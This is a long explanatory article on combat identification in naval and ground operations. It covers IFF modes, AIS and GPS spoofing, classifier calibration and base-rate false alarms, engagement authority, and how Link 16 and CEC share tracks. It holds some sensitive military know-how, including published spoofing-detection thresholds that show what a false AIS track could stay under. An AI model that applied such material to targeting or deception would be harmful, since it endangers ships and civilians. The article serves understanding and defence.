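# Using shared sensor data to resolve uncertain target identities in naval and ground operations

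## Detecting, classifying and identifying a contact

Combat identification means determining what a detected object is and whose side it is on. The definition in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US doctrine for air defence, requires accuracy "sufficient to support an engagement decision", meaning a decision on whether to attack. The 2023 edition changed one verb in that definition, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. No single sensor can identify every object, so forces combine reports from several units, and some use software that proposes an identification for a person to accept or reject.

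Suppose a warship's radar shows one contact, 60 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres per second. If it keeps its course and speed, it will be overhead in four minutes. The ship sends a coded radio query and gets no reply. A second warship to the east and a patrol aircraft to the north also report something in roughly the same place. The contact could be an attacker, or it could be a friendly or civil aircraft whose transponder has failed.

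### Four questions about one contact

Detection establishes only that something is probably there, because an echo stood out from the noise. Tracking joins successive echoes into a running record, called a track, of the contact's position, motion and whatever else the crew learns about it. Classification means deciding what kind of object it is. A contact moving at 250 metres per second is not a helicopter or a balloon, and a distinctive radar emission might narrow it down to one type of fighter. Identification means deciding whose side it is on.

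Classification and identification are separate questions, though easily confused, and answering one often leaves the other open. Two opposing air forces may fly the same fighter, so a crew can classify the aircraft correctly and still not know its side. A valid coded reply marks a friend without revealing whether the friend is a tanker or a bomber. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes a design from Airbus Defence and Space that keeps the two separate. One list of possible answers combines allegiance with civil or military status, and another covers platforms, from fighter and bomber to glider and balloon.

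Reports from the two other units in the example add evidence about the contact only if all three units are tracking the same aircraft. Deciding whether they are is called association, and a wrong match attaches one aircraft's evidence to another aircraft's track. In Bodenmüller's design, the software compares each positional report with the existing tracks and starts a new track when none fits.

The evidence comes from several sources and networks. Identification friend or foe (IFF), used in the example, sends a coded radio question that a friendly transponder answers; Mode 5 is its current encrypted military form. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is the broadcast in which ships report their own name, type and position. Electronic support measures (ESM) are receivers that recognise a contact by its radar or radio emissions. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that classifies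 objects in camera, infrared or radar data. Ground moving target indicator (GMTI) radar detects moving vehicles and vessels from the air. Link 16 is a military data link over which units exchange tracks, identities and their own positions. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) explains that Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a US Navy network, shares radar and IFF measurements instead of finished tracks, so that a ship can fire at a target its own radar cannot detect.

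### Identity categories and permission to fire

Crews describe the result with a fixed set of terms from NATO and US standards (STANAG 1241 and MIL-STD-6016). The table applies six of these categories to the contact above. The right-hand column is only illustrative because commanders set the actual criteria for each operation.

| Identity | What might put the contact there |
|---|---|
| Unknown | The crew has assessed the track and cannot yet decide |
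| Assumed friend | It follows a return route that the force reserves for its own aircraft, but still sends no reply |
| Friend | It answers the encrypted IFF query at the second attempt |
| Neutral | Its position, height and time match an airliner's flight plan, and its pilot answers on the civil emergency frequency |
| Suspect | It leaves a civil air route, turns toward the ship and ignores radio calls |
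| Hostile | The patrol aircraft's crew watch it release a weapon at the second warship |

Many displays add "pending" for a track that nobody has assessed yet. Under the definition in NATO's glossary of terms, *AAP-06(2019)* (2019), a crew may give a contact even the firmest friendly label, "friend", when the country or group behind it is only presumed to be friendly.

Labeling a track "hostile" does not by itself give permission to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish three powers. Identification authority is the power to assign the label. Commit authority allows a commander to prepare an attack, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a battery to track the contact. Engagement authority is the power to decide to shoot. A senior commander may delegate commit authority to a sector but keep engagement authority, so that a local unit does not escalate a conflict by accident.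 Even when one unit holds both, committing and engaging remain separate decisions.

The effect of a label depends on the orders in force. Under the weapons control status "weapons free", an air-defence crew may fire at anything it has not positively recognised as friendly. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at contacts it has recognised as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. The unanswered contact in the example is therefore in far more danger under "free" than under "tight", even though its label is the same. Commanders can also change the meaning of "hostile" and the criteria for engaging during an operation.

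Unit commanders keep the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, whatever identity the contact has been assigned. A crew may therefore fire at a contact it had labelled unknown a minute before, or hold its fire on a hostile track.

### The people who assign an identity

On a warship, operators at consoles in the combat information centre watch tracks from the ship's own sensors and from other units. Some maintain the tracks and their identities, and others control weapons. The captain, or an officer who holds the captain's authority for that watch, decides whether to engage. A ground air-defence post does the same job in less space, often with a few people in a vehicle-mounted shelter linked to a higher headquarters, which may hold the authority to identify, to engage, or both.

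In US practice, the joint force commander approves the criteria that crews use to identify contacts, and normally delegates identification authority to the area air defence commander, who may pass it on to regional and sector commanders. Tactical units usually carry out the policy, on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's condition that the tactical commander can identify contacts in real time. Crews apply the criteria through an identification matrix, a logic tree that sorts a track into a category. They keep applying it for as long as the track exists, so the track's category can change.

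Ponsford (2018), in *Role of cognition in a future naval combat management system*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, describes the combat management system as the connection between a ship's sensors and its weapons. This software takes in sensor data, recommends actions, and helps operators to understand the situation, plan and replan. Ponsford says the system supports objective reasoning, while subjective action belongs to the commander. The division is less clear in practice, because the software cannot propose an identity without somebody's earlier judgement about which kinds of contact to expect and how bad each mistake would be. In Bodenmüller's design, engineers load a table of losses for wrong decisions. They supply a different table for when the alert state rises from peace to tension or a contact enters the ship's self-defence zone, so the same evidence can then produce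 a different proposed identity.

Some systems assign the identity automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list aircraft carriers, ships with the Aegis combat system and the Patriot missile system among those with this function. It reduces the crew's workload and speeds up identification when contacts saturate the defence. In the same passage, the Joint Chiefs note that it can also misidentify contacts, which can lead to attacks on friends or civilians or accidental protection of the enemy.

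### Two ways of being wrong

A crew can treat a friend or a civilian as hostile, or it can treat an attacker as harmless. The first mistake is usually called friendly fire, but the term describes it poorly. *AAP-06(2019)* defines friendly fire as the use of weapons against an intended enemy that unintentionally harms friendly people or property. That definition includes a shell that falls short of a correctly identified target, but excludes an attack on a civilian airliner mistaken for an enemy. Air-defence crews call an attacker that gets through a "leaker".

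With the evidence fixed, a crew can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Let *p* be the probability, given everything the crew knows, that the contact is an attacker. Let *A* be the cost of treating an attacker as harmless and *F* the cost of treating a friend or civilian as hostile. If those are the only two choices, treating the contact as hostile has the lower expected cost when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say when

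*p* > *F* / (*A* + *F*).

No threshold eliminates both mistakes. If a commander considers them equally bad, the threshold is one half. If missing an attacker seems nine times as bad, because a single missile could sink a ship with several hundred people aboard, the threshold drops to one in ten. Nine out of ten contacts exactly at that threshold are harmless. A commander who reverses the weights will wait for 90 per cent certainty and let through some attackers that never reach it.

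Better evidence can reduce both, because it pushes *p* toward zero for harmless contacts and toward one for attackers. But evidence takes time to collect. If the ship in the example must fire before the contact comes within 20 kilometres, the crew has 160 seconds. If it spends 60 of them sending a radio warning and waiting for an answer, the contact flies another 15 kilometres. Sending a fighter to look, if one is available and can arrive in time, is much better than either option in the formula. As time runs out, the crew loses these intermediate options one by one, until it is left with little more than a choice between the two errors. The crew must also meet its legal duty to verify the target in the time that remains.

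US doctrine leaves the commander to decide how much confidence an identification needs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish positive identification, which rests on physical evidence such as an IFF reply or a visual sighting, from procedural identification, which rests on behaviour. Under procedural rules, a crew assumes that an aircraft is friendly while it keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times. If it breaks the rules and nothing else identifies it, the crew may assume that it is hostile. A pilot who is lost or flying a damaged aircraft can break the rules without hostile intent. The doctrine accepts that against many simultaneous attacks by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, a commander may need to use lower-confidence methods and run a higher risk of friendly fire to stop an attacker from reaching its target.

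The National Research Council reported in 2000 that US fighters had to engage at distances significantly shorter than their missiles' range, because the rules of engagement required an identification that pilots could not make farther out. Its committee believed that networks carrying all the available information to the fighters and their radar aircraft would allow them to use the full range. This was an expert forecast rather than a trial result, but it illustrates the basic reason for sharing sensor data, which is that other units may supply the missing evidence in time.

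### Sea and air contacts, and contacts on the ground

Identification seems easiest over open water and at normal flying heights, where contacts are comparatively few, little obscures them, and many carry a transponder that transmits their identity. Aircraft also follow routes and flight plans, which procedural identification can use. A missing transponder reply or a departure from the route is easy to notice, but it does not prove hostility.

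This advantage shrinks near the shore. Ponsford points to the small, fast boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy, which are hard to detect and which a warship may be unable to identify positively even after detecting them. They can also attack in swarms, so a warship's crew must identify many boats at once. Canadian warships also carry out fisheries patrols and counter-piracy work, where they more often need to determine what a boat's crew intends than which navy it belongs to. Pirates tend to approach from astern, where both radar and lookouts cover the target vessel poorly.

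A ground-based air-defence battery watches the sky, and its picture has much in common with a ship's air picture. A unit looking for vehicles and troops on land has a harder task. Vehicles that stop drop out of a radar picture that depends on motion. Trees and hills can hide them, and they share roads with civilian traffic that carries nothing like an IFF transponder. The National Research Council listed detection under foliage and target recognition among the leading sensor problems, and proposed linking GMTI radars on several aircraft to get a more continuous view in mountainous country. Even continuous tracking would not show which side a vehicle is on. Friendly-force tracking, in which units report their own positions, helps a crew avoid attacking its own side, but a vehicle that sends no such report may be enemy or civilian. A separate NATO agreement, *Identification of Land Forces on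 the Battlefield* (2010), covers how allied troops recognise one another.

Small drones are creating in the air some of the identification problems found on the ground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff observed in 2017 that many friendly drones carry no IFF equipment and look similar or identical to enemy models. A missing IFF reply or a drone's shape is therefore of little use to the crew. The Joint Chiefs' remedy is a set of detailed rules, agreed in advance, on where and how friendly drones may fly. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) includes small drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike, among the threats that complicate the defence of air bases. It provides for the base commander, if delegated the authority, to run that defence locally, either independently or as part of a wider air-defence system.

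## How sensors and classifiers turn signals into declarations

Crews and identification software usually work with declarations rather than a sensor's raw signal. A declaration is a short, standard report about a contact, such as "no valid reply" or "wheeled vehicle". It is strong evidence for one kind of contact only if other kinds seldom produce it. Attackers, airliners and friends can all fail to answer a coded query, so "no valid reply" does little to distinguish them. A correct reply is strong evidence of a friend, because almost nobody else can give one.

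IFF, friendly position reports and AIS are cooperative sources, so they work only if the contact carries the right transmitter and its crew leaves it on. ESM, GMTI radar and ATR are non-cooperative and use whatever the contact emits or reflects, whether or not its crew wants to be identified. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), a chapter of a study for the US Congress, compares the two approaches. Cooperative systems reach farther and cost less per vehicle or aircraft, but they become useful only when virtually every friendly unit in the area has one. Non-cooperative systems can sometimes positively identify an enemy, but to do so they rely on small differences in equipment, which an opponent can hide and which may not exist. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Syrian troops on the US side had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis.

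### IFF replies and IFF silence

An IFF interrogator's antenna turns with the ship's radar antenna. When the radar detects a contact, the interrogator transmits a query in the same direction. The contact's transponder replies in all directions on a slightly higher frequency, and the ship's equipment matches the reply to the radar echo by bearing. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, from the same 1993 study, describes the pulses of Mark XII, the system then in service. In its ordinary modes, the query is a pair of pulses. A gap of 8 microseconds between them indicates a request for the aircraft's individual code, and a gap of 21 microseconds indicates a request for its altitude. The reply has 12 time slots, each with or without a pulse, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible codes. Airliners use the same frequencies and some of the same modes, so a reply in those modes proves little about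 whose side an aircraft is on.

The encrypted modes provide proof that a target is friendly. In Mode 4, up to 32 coded pulses in the query show the transponder that a friend sent it, and the transponder ignores any other query. An enemy can still record a valid exchange and replay it. According to Asia Times, Mode 4 codes change once a day and Mode 5 codes change every few seconds, so a Mode 5 recording stops working almost at once. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal 2014 report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes two other features. Transponders delay each reply by a random amount so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. A crew about to fire can also send a "lethal interrogation", a last query that a Mode 5 transponder answers even in standby.

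A valid reply is therefore strong evidence that there is a friendly transponder in that direction, which doesn't quite establish that the contact is a friend. If an attacker flies close to a friend, or the equipment attaches the reply to the wrong echo, the attacker gets the friendly label. The test office's report for 2009, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, listed false targets and "track swapping" among the faults of early Mode 5 equipment.

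A missing reply has many more possible causes. A friend's transponder may be broken, jammed, set to the wrong code or off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they switched off their IFF as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that replying to a query would reveal them. The querying unit can also be at fault. DOT&E found that the Aegis system could not come online at first during a joint exercise in June 2013 because the published procedure for starting its Mode 5 interrogator was wrong. Both Aegis and Patriot also needed to improve their use of lethal interrogation. The equipment was still entering service at the time, and the Navy has since corrected the manuals. But IFF faults were also present aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg when its crew misidentified friendly aircraft.

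An invented example shows how different the two declarations are. Suppose a force has 200 aircraft in the air, with 20 airliners and 4 attackers nearby, and 95 per cent of its own aircraft answer the encrypted query. The crew receives 190 valid replies, all from friends as long as no attacker can forge one. The 34 silent contacts are 10 friends, 20 airliners and 4 attackers, so fewer than one in eight is hostile. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* draws the same conclusion for wars in which the United States controls the air: most unidentified aircraft will be friendly, and a missing reply will probably not justify firing. In Breaking Defense's *just like top gun* (2020), a speaker named Beissner says engaging requires both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile"; IFF cannot supply the second.

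### Friendly position reports

A friendly unit can also report its position without waiting for a query. On Link 16 this message is called precise participant location and identification (PPLI), and ground forces have similar systems under names such as Blue Force Tracking. The input is the unit's own navigation fix, and the declaration is that a friendly unit is at this position at this time. A radar contact in the same place is probably that unit.

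The match depends on an accurate position and a recent report. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second moves 3 kilometres in 12 seconds, and a truck doing 15 metres per second covers 900 metres in a minute. An old report can therefore leave a friend unprotected at its current position and protect whatever has moved into its previous one. *Avoiding Fratricide* reports that misplaced artillery fire in the Second World War often came from an observer who had located the target correctly relative to himself but reported his own position wrongly. Satellite navigation removed much of that error, but jamming can reintroduce it.

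If every friendly unit reported its exact position all the time, a crew could recognise every friend, and in an area without civilians it could find the enemy by elimination. *Avoiding Fratricide* cites a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared when the forces had either perfect tactical knowledge or perfect IFF. Real forces have neither, and in 1991 troops mistook lost American armoured personnel carriers for Iraqi ones because the vehicles were cutting across the direction of the advance.

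### AIS and false ships

AIS is cooperative too, but it has no encryption to keep impostors out. It began as a way for ships to avoid collisions, and the International Maritime Organization requires it on passenger ships and on vessels above 300 gross tons. A ship broadcasts its name, type, position, speed, course, draught, destination and an identity number, the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI).

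Bodenmüller's software has to derive a military identity from this information. Ideally it looks up the vessel in an intelligence database, but ships usually don't have one aboard. Without one, the software extracts the three digits of the MMSI that show the country of registration (232, for example, is one of the United Kingdom's codes) and uses a table to convert the country into an allegiance. To separate civil from military ships, it consults a list of known numbers or, failing that, the "type of ship" entry in the broadcast. This evidence is weak even when everyone is honest, because owners can register a ship in a country with which they have no other connection, and the ship type is whatever somebody entered when setting up the transponder.

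A dishonest crew can enter another ship's number, and someone ashore can broadcast a signal for a ship that does not exist. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reported that in November 2026 an Iranian oil tanker with no track record appeared to sail past a US blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. A tracking service concluded that the tanker did not exist, according to Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026). FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), which relays other outlets' reporting, adds that satellite images showed no vessel making the reported movements.

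A ship can also broadcast a false position without its crew intending to. Its AIS transponder takes the position from a satellite receiver, and civilian GPS signals are typically unencrypted, so a stronger counterfeit signal can mislead every receiver in an area. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched for such interference in the broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. Their software predicts each ship's next position by assuming that the ship holds its speed and course. It flags any report more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, any speed above 60 knots and any position on land. A single flag may be noise, so the software records an episode only when at least 70 per cent of the reports in a 30-minute window are anomalous. It then checks whether many ships in the same area have anomalous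 reports at the same time, which suggests outside interference rather than one transmitter that is faulty or deliberately set to send false positions.

The method found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of GPS spoofing. One was in the Red Sea near Sudan in January 2025. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground at the same location that May after a spoofing incident. The method is useful for mapping dangerous waters, but its thresholds are too loose for a warship judging one contact. A ship can report a position that is off by 4 kilometres without triggering the distance check, and a crew with four minutes to decide cannot collect the half hour of data the method requires.

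Other parts of the broadcast can expose a false position sooner. In March 2026, ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to be sailing in straight lines toward the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking company MarineTraffic noticed that these tracks disagreed with the ships' reported headings (Schuler, 2026, *Electronic Fog of War*). A ship's heading normally comes from its compass, which a false satellite signal does not affect.

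A warship also has its own radar, which does not depend on the contact's broadcasts. If there is no echo at the AIS position, the ship is somewhere else or does not exist. If there is an echo, the crew can compare its speed, course and rough size with the broadcast. They can separately check a ship register to see whether the number, name and type belong together. A forger who copies a real ship's details will pass that check, and the crew may discover the fraud only when the real ship turns up elsewhere or a camera shows the wrong hull. In Bodenmüller's design, a large enough discrepancy triggers an alert, and the operator can discard the AIS evidence or mark the contact as a spoofing target.

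A false broadcast still does not prove hostile intent, because the crew may be a victim of jamming or may be evading sanctions. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which describes a similar detection tool, reports flags around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may just be data errors. A missing broadcast is also ambiguous, because a tanker's crew may switch off AIS for security or for concealment, and radar and satellites can detect the ship either way (Sharma, 2026, *Dark Transits in Hormuz*). Strange AIS tracks are ordinary near Hormuz, where jamming was affecting the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day in November 2026 (Harding, 2026, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*).

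### Emissions, engines and moving vehicles

An ESM receiver measures the frequency and modulation of a signal and, if the signal comes from a radar, the shape of the pulses and how often they repeat. Software compares these measurements with a library and declares a type of emitter. The receiver transmits nothing, so it does not reveal the ship's position. But the declaration covers only the emitter, and the crew still has to infer the platform and then the side. A patrol boat and a fishing boat may carry the same commercial navigation radar. Differences in equipment sometimes help identify the side. *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that two air forces with the same aircraft may fit different radios and radars. A contact that transmits nothing produces no declaration. A single receiver also measures direction much better than distance, so when two contacts lie on the same bearing, the crew may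 not know which of them sent the signal.

The ship's radar can extract a similar clue from an aircraft's engines. Rotating fan blades shift the frequency of the echo slightly, in a pattern that differs between engine types. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* notes that the method recognises engines, not aircraft. It should distinguish a fighter from a transport, because a fighter's fans are smaller and spin faster, but it cannot distinguish a Boeing 757 airliner from a C-17 military transport, since both use the same engine. The method also works only from certain angles.

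GMTI radar uses the same frequency shift on a larger scale to detect moving objects. A NATO standard, STANAG 4607, defines its reports, which can include a target's class, such as wheeled vehicle, non-wheeled vehicle, helicopter or maritime target, and optionally a probability for that class. Even a correct report of a wheeled vehicle doesn't distinguish between a missile launcher, an ambulance and a bus. Bodenmüller considers the classes coarse but good enough for classification. Successive reports on one vehicle can disagree, so his design can average their probabilities and make a declaration only when the average passes a threshold. He also tells engineers to ask the manufacturer how to interpret the class and the probability, since 70 per cent from one radar may not mean the same as 70 per cent from another.

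### From an image to class scores

ATR software finds the regions of an image that might contain a target and then assigns each region to a class, the two stages that *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) sets out. Infrared sensors can capture that image through smoke that blocks visible light, and radar can capture it through rain that stops infrared, but a longer wavelength gives a coarser image from the same size of lens or antenna. The smallest angle that a sensor can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its lens or antenna. At 10 kilometres, an infrared camera with a 10-centimetre lens and a wavelength of 10 micrometres can separate points about 1 metre apart. A radar with a 1-metre antenna and a wavelength of 3 centimetres can only separate points about 300 metres apart, which is too coarse to recognise a truck. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR)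 overcomes this limit by combining echoes from many positions along an aircraft's flight path, as if the antenna were as long as that stretch of the path.

Many current classifiers are neural networks. The network converts the pixels into one number for each class, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, and a standard formula turns those numbers into scores that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

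If the numbers for fishing boat, patrol boat and tug are 2, 1 and 0, the scores are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. In Bodenmüller's design, the camera software passes class probabilities like these directly to the fusion software.

The scores add up to one whatever the picture contains. If all three numbers were 10 lower, as might happen if the object resembled none of the classes, the formula would still return 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Unless engineers add a separate test for unfamiliar objects, the classifier will label an oil platform as some kind of boat.

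Engineers test a classifier by running it on images whose true classes they know and counting the results in a confusion matrix. Each row is a true class, and each column is a declared class. The figures here are invented, with 100 images of each vehicle.

| True class | Declared tank | Declared armoured carrier | Declared truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Armoured carrier | 15 | 80 | 5 |
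| Truck | 1 | 4 | 95 |

This classifier is right 88 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't show which classes it confuses. It declares 15 per cent of armoured carriers to be tanks, but only 1 per cent of trucks. Each row of the confusion matrix gives the probability of each declaration for one true class, which is the form that fusion software needs.

The confusion matrix counts only the class with the highest score, so it does not show whether the scores are reliable. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the images scored at 80 per cent belong to the declared class. Testers check this by grouping images with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that the classifier got right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A classifier that scores every answer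 at 99 per cent but is right 90 per cent of the time has an expected calibration error of 9 percentage points, and it makes ten times as many mistakes as an operator would expect from its scores.

Estimating how far to trust a sensor under the present conditions can make its figures more realistic. Arévalo Nogales (2024), in *Multiplatform sensor fusion*, describes an Airbus method that compares a sensor's past measurements with AIS records and trains a model to predict the error from circumstances such as the time of day and the distance to the object. The method confirmed that detections are worse in images taken against the sun, in poor light or from too far away. However, the model learns from ships that broadcast AIS, while crews need it most for contacts that do not. False AIS positions in the records would also make an accurate sensor appear inaccurate.

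### New scenes, new angles and missing vehicles

A classifier's accuracy on familiar images is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. In the preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested a modern network on MSTAR, a set of SAR images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years. The network identified the vehicle correctly 99.1 per cent of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the narrow border that remained. It still scored 73.3 per cent using only the ground around the vehicles, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

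Shaya repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. The network scored 90.8 per cent on whole images and 63.3 per cent with the vehicle removed, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. After training on bare soil and sandstone, the network scored 96.8 per cent on held-out images of those scenes and 22.8 per cent on images of factory, urban and woodland scenes. Restricting it to the vehicle and its immediate surroundings raised its score on the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the wider background had been lowering its score. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images did no better, at 16.8 per cent.

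The fall from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent is probably larger than a military user would see. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a truck, and confusing two similar cars would rarely matter. The 96.8 per cent figure is also inflated, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and held-out images from the training scenes may closely resemble training images. Even so, most of the loss remained after Shaya removed the background, so cropping the picture does not solve the problem.

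A change in depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down at the ground, reduced accuracy similarly. Accuracy was between 71 and 89 per cent at the training angles. With the amount of training data fixed, it averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images at the angle that mattered most. Shaya did not test whether a much larger collection would help.

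Shaya's most important result for identification is that filling most of the gaps in a library of vehicle images can make a network worse at recognising the vehicles whose gaps remain. Shaya trained a network on 30 types of vehicle at two angles, 15 and 60 degrees, and on another 10 types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, the network correctly identified the 30 complete types 69 per cent of the time and the other 10 only 9 per cent of the time. When no vehicle had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy at that angle was 22 per cent. With the partly filled library, the network assigned 89.5 per cent of the 60-degree images of the 10 incomplete types to one of the 30 complete types. It had apparently learned that any vehicle seen at 60 degrees must be one of the types it had been shown at that angle.

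Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the published counts show only which class the network chose, not how high its score was, and the network had no "unknown" class to choose. The errors are still dangerous in practice, because an operator would see good performance on most vehicles and get no warning about the rest. Shaya's remedy doesn't require a better network. The collection angle is always known, so software can compare it with the nearest library entry for each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The preprint also mentions parallel work on ships in satellite radar images, where location and ship size explain much of what the models learn. If that holds up, a classifier trained in one sea could go wrong in another for the same reason the vehicle classifier failed in new scenes.

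### Few hostile contacts, many false alarms

A classifier that performs as well in the field as it did in testing can still be wrong about most of the contacts it flags. Suppose a patrol meets 1,000 contacts, 10 of them hostile, and its classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on both hostile and harmless contacts. It flags 9 or 10 of the hostile contacts, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 990 harmless ones, which is 49 or 50. The crew sees about 59 warnings, and only 16 per cent of them are for hostile contacts.

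The absence of a warning is much more reliable than a warning. About 941 contacts get no warning on each such patrol, and the classifier misses an average of only one hostile contact every two patrols. For even half of the warnings to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent without making the classifier miss more attackers.

Tests often hide this problem because they use similar numbers of each class. With 500 hostile and 500 harmless contacts, the same classifier would give 500 warnings, 475 of them correct, so a score of 95 per cent would be perfectly calibrated. On the patrol, five out of six contacts given that score would be harmless.

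## How separate units share data and agree on one track

A patrol aircraft can receive an IFF reply that a ship misses, and a second ship may have a clear view past a headland that blocks the first ship's radar. The network has to deliver that evidence in time and software aboard the receiving ship has to attach it to the right track, but either step can fail.

### Measurements, tracks and evidence

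Units can share their raw measurements, the finished tracks that they compute from them, or the evidence behind an identity.

| What units share | What the receiver can check | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements, as in CEC | Whether each radar report fits the others, because the receiver computes the track itself | Very high capacity, very short delays and special equipment on every unit |
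| Finished tracks and identities, as in Link 16 and Link 22 | Whether the track matches one of its own, but seldom why the sender chose that identity | Modest capacity, with reports that may be several seconds old |
| Evidence behind an identity, such as "valid Mode 5 reply at 14:02" | Whether the evidence is new, recent and strong enough under its own rules | Little capacity, because evidence changes slowly, but all units must describe it in the same way |

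The volume of data depends heavily on what the units share. Suppose five ships all track the same 100 aircraft with radars that turn once every four seconds. Sharing every measurement takes 125 reports a second. If only one ship reports each aircraft, once every 12 seconds, the total drops to about 8 a second. Sharing new identity evidence takes fewer than 2 reports a second if one piece turns up per aircraft per minute.

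The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a US military manual, explains how units on Link 16 take turns to transmit. Each 12-second frame is divided into 1,536 time slots of just under 8 milliseconds. Planners assign the slots in advance to units and jobs, such as surveillance tracks or friendly position reports. A unit with one slot per frame for a job may have to wait up to 12 seconds to send a report. In exchange, the network is hard to disable. It needs one unit's clock to start up but can then run for hours without it, and its terminals change frequency 77,000 times a second to resist jamming. The terminals reach only units in line of sight, so a ship beyond the horizon needs a relay. Link 22, a newer NATO link, can carry similar track messages beyond the horizon by high-frequency radio, but at lower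 data rates.

A finished track leaves out how the sender identified the target. If a message carries only the category "friend", the receiving crew cannot tell whether the sender had an encrypted IFF reply or merely saw the aircraft on a return route. Sending the evidence too would answer that question and help the receiver avoid counting one report twice. The evidence would not make the track's position more accurate, and it would do harm if the receiver attached it to the wrong aircraft.

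### How CEC builds a composite track

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory conceived CEC in the 1970s, and its 1995 article *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* describes how the network works. Once a ship's radar has at least a tentative track on a new target, it passes its measurements to a processor, which sends them to every other ship and aircraft in the network. Each measurement gives range, bearing, elevation and, if the radar can supply it, the speed at which the target is approaching or receding. IFF replies enter the network as measurements too.

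The processor on each receiving unit then converts the remote measurements into that unit's coordinates, a step called gridlock. Every ship's estimate of its own position and heading contains some error, and a radar may point slightly to one side of the direction its software records. The processor compares local and remote radar measurements and corrects for the difference.

Next, it combines the measurements and gives more weight to the accurate ones. A standard way to do this for two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with typical errors *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, is

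*x* = (*x*₁/*σ*₁² + *x*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

If one radar's error is 50 metres and the other's is 100, the better radar gets four times the weight and the combined error is about 45 metres. The gain is much larger when the radars view the target from different directions. A radar that measures range to within 50 metres but has a bearing error of 0.2 degrees misplaces a target 60 kilometres away by about 210 metres sideways. A second radar of the same type, viewing the target at right angles to the first, measures that sideways position as range, to within 50 metres.

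Every unit does this calculation itself from the same data, so all of them should produce the same composite track with the same track number. When one ship's radar loses the target, the ship keeps tracking it using the other units' measurements. A radar can also use the shared track to point in exactly the right direction. A modern radar can then acquire the target with a single high-power look, instead of waiting for the several detections it would usually need.

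CEC also aims to give each track the same identity on every unit. An operator on one designated unit enters identification rules, based on IFF replies, speed and position relative to borders and airways, and every unit applies them. In a 1994 trial, the rules classified most tracks as "unknown assumed friendly", while the ship due to fire labelled the target drone "unknown assumed enemy" just after its launch. Common rules remove one source of disagreement, but a badly written rule will produce the same wrong identity on every ship.

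This requires far more equipment than a conventional data link. Each early set had 30 microprocessors, an atomic clock and an antenna of about 1,000 elements that could exchange data with only one other unit at a time. The set weighed about 9,000 pounds (4 tonnes), but the Navy's carrier-based radar aircraft could take only 550 pounds (250 kilograms). The laboratory judged the network to be several orders of magnitude better than conventional links in capacity, update rate and nearly every other category. Engineers also had to add filtering against false tracks, because a false-track rate that one ship's crew can tolerate becomes too high when every unit receives every other unit's false tracks.

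### The test record of CEC

In early 1994, five ships tested CEC off Virginia amid dense air traffic and heavy jamming, and all five built the same picture. That June, near Puerto Rico, ships fired missiles at drones using radar data from other ships. The missiles came within lethal distance in almost all cases, including some in which jamming may have kept the firing ship from detecting the drone. The laboratory had led both the development and the tests, so independent results matter more.

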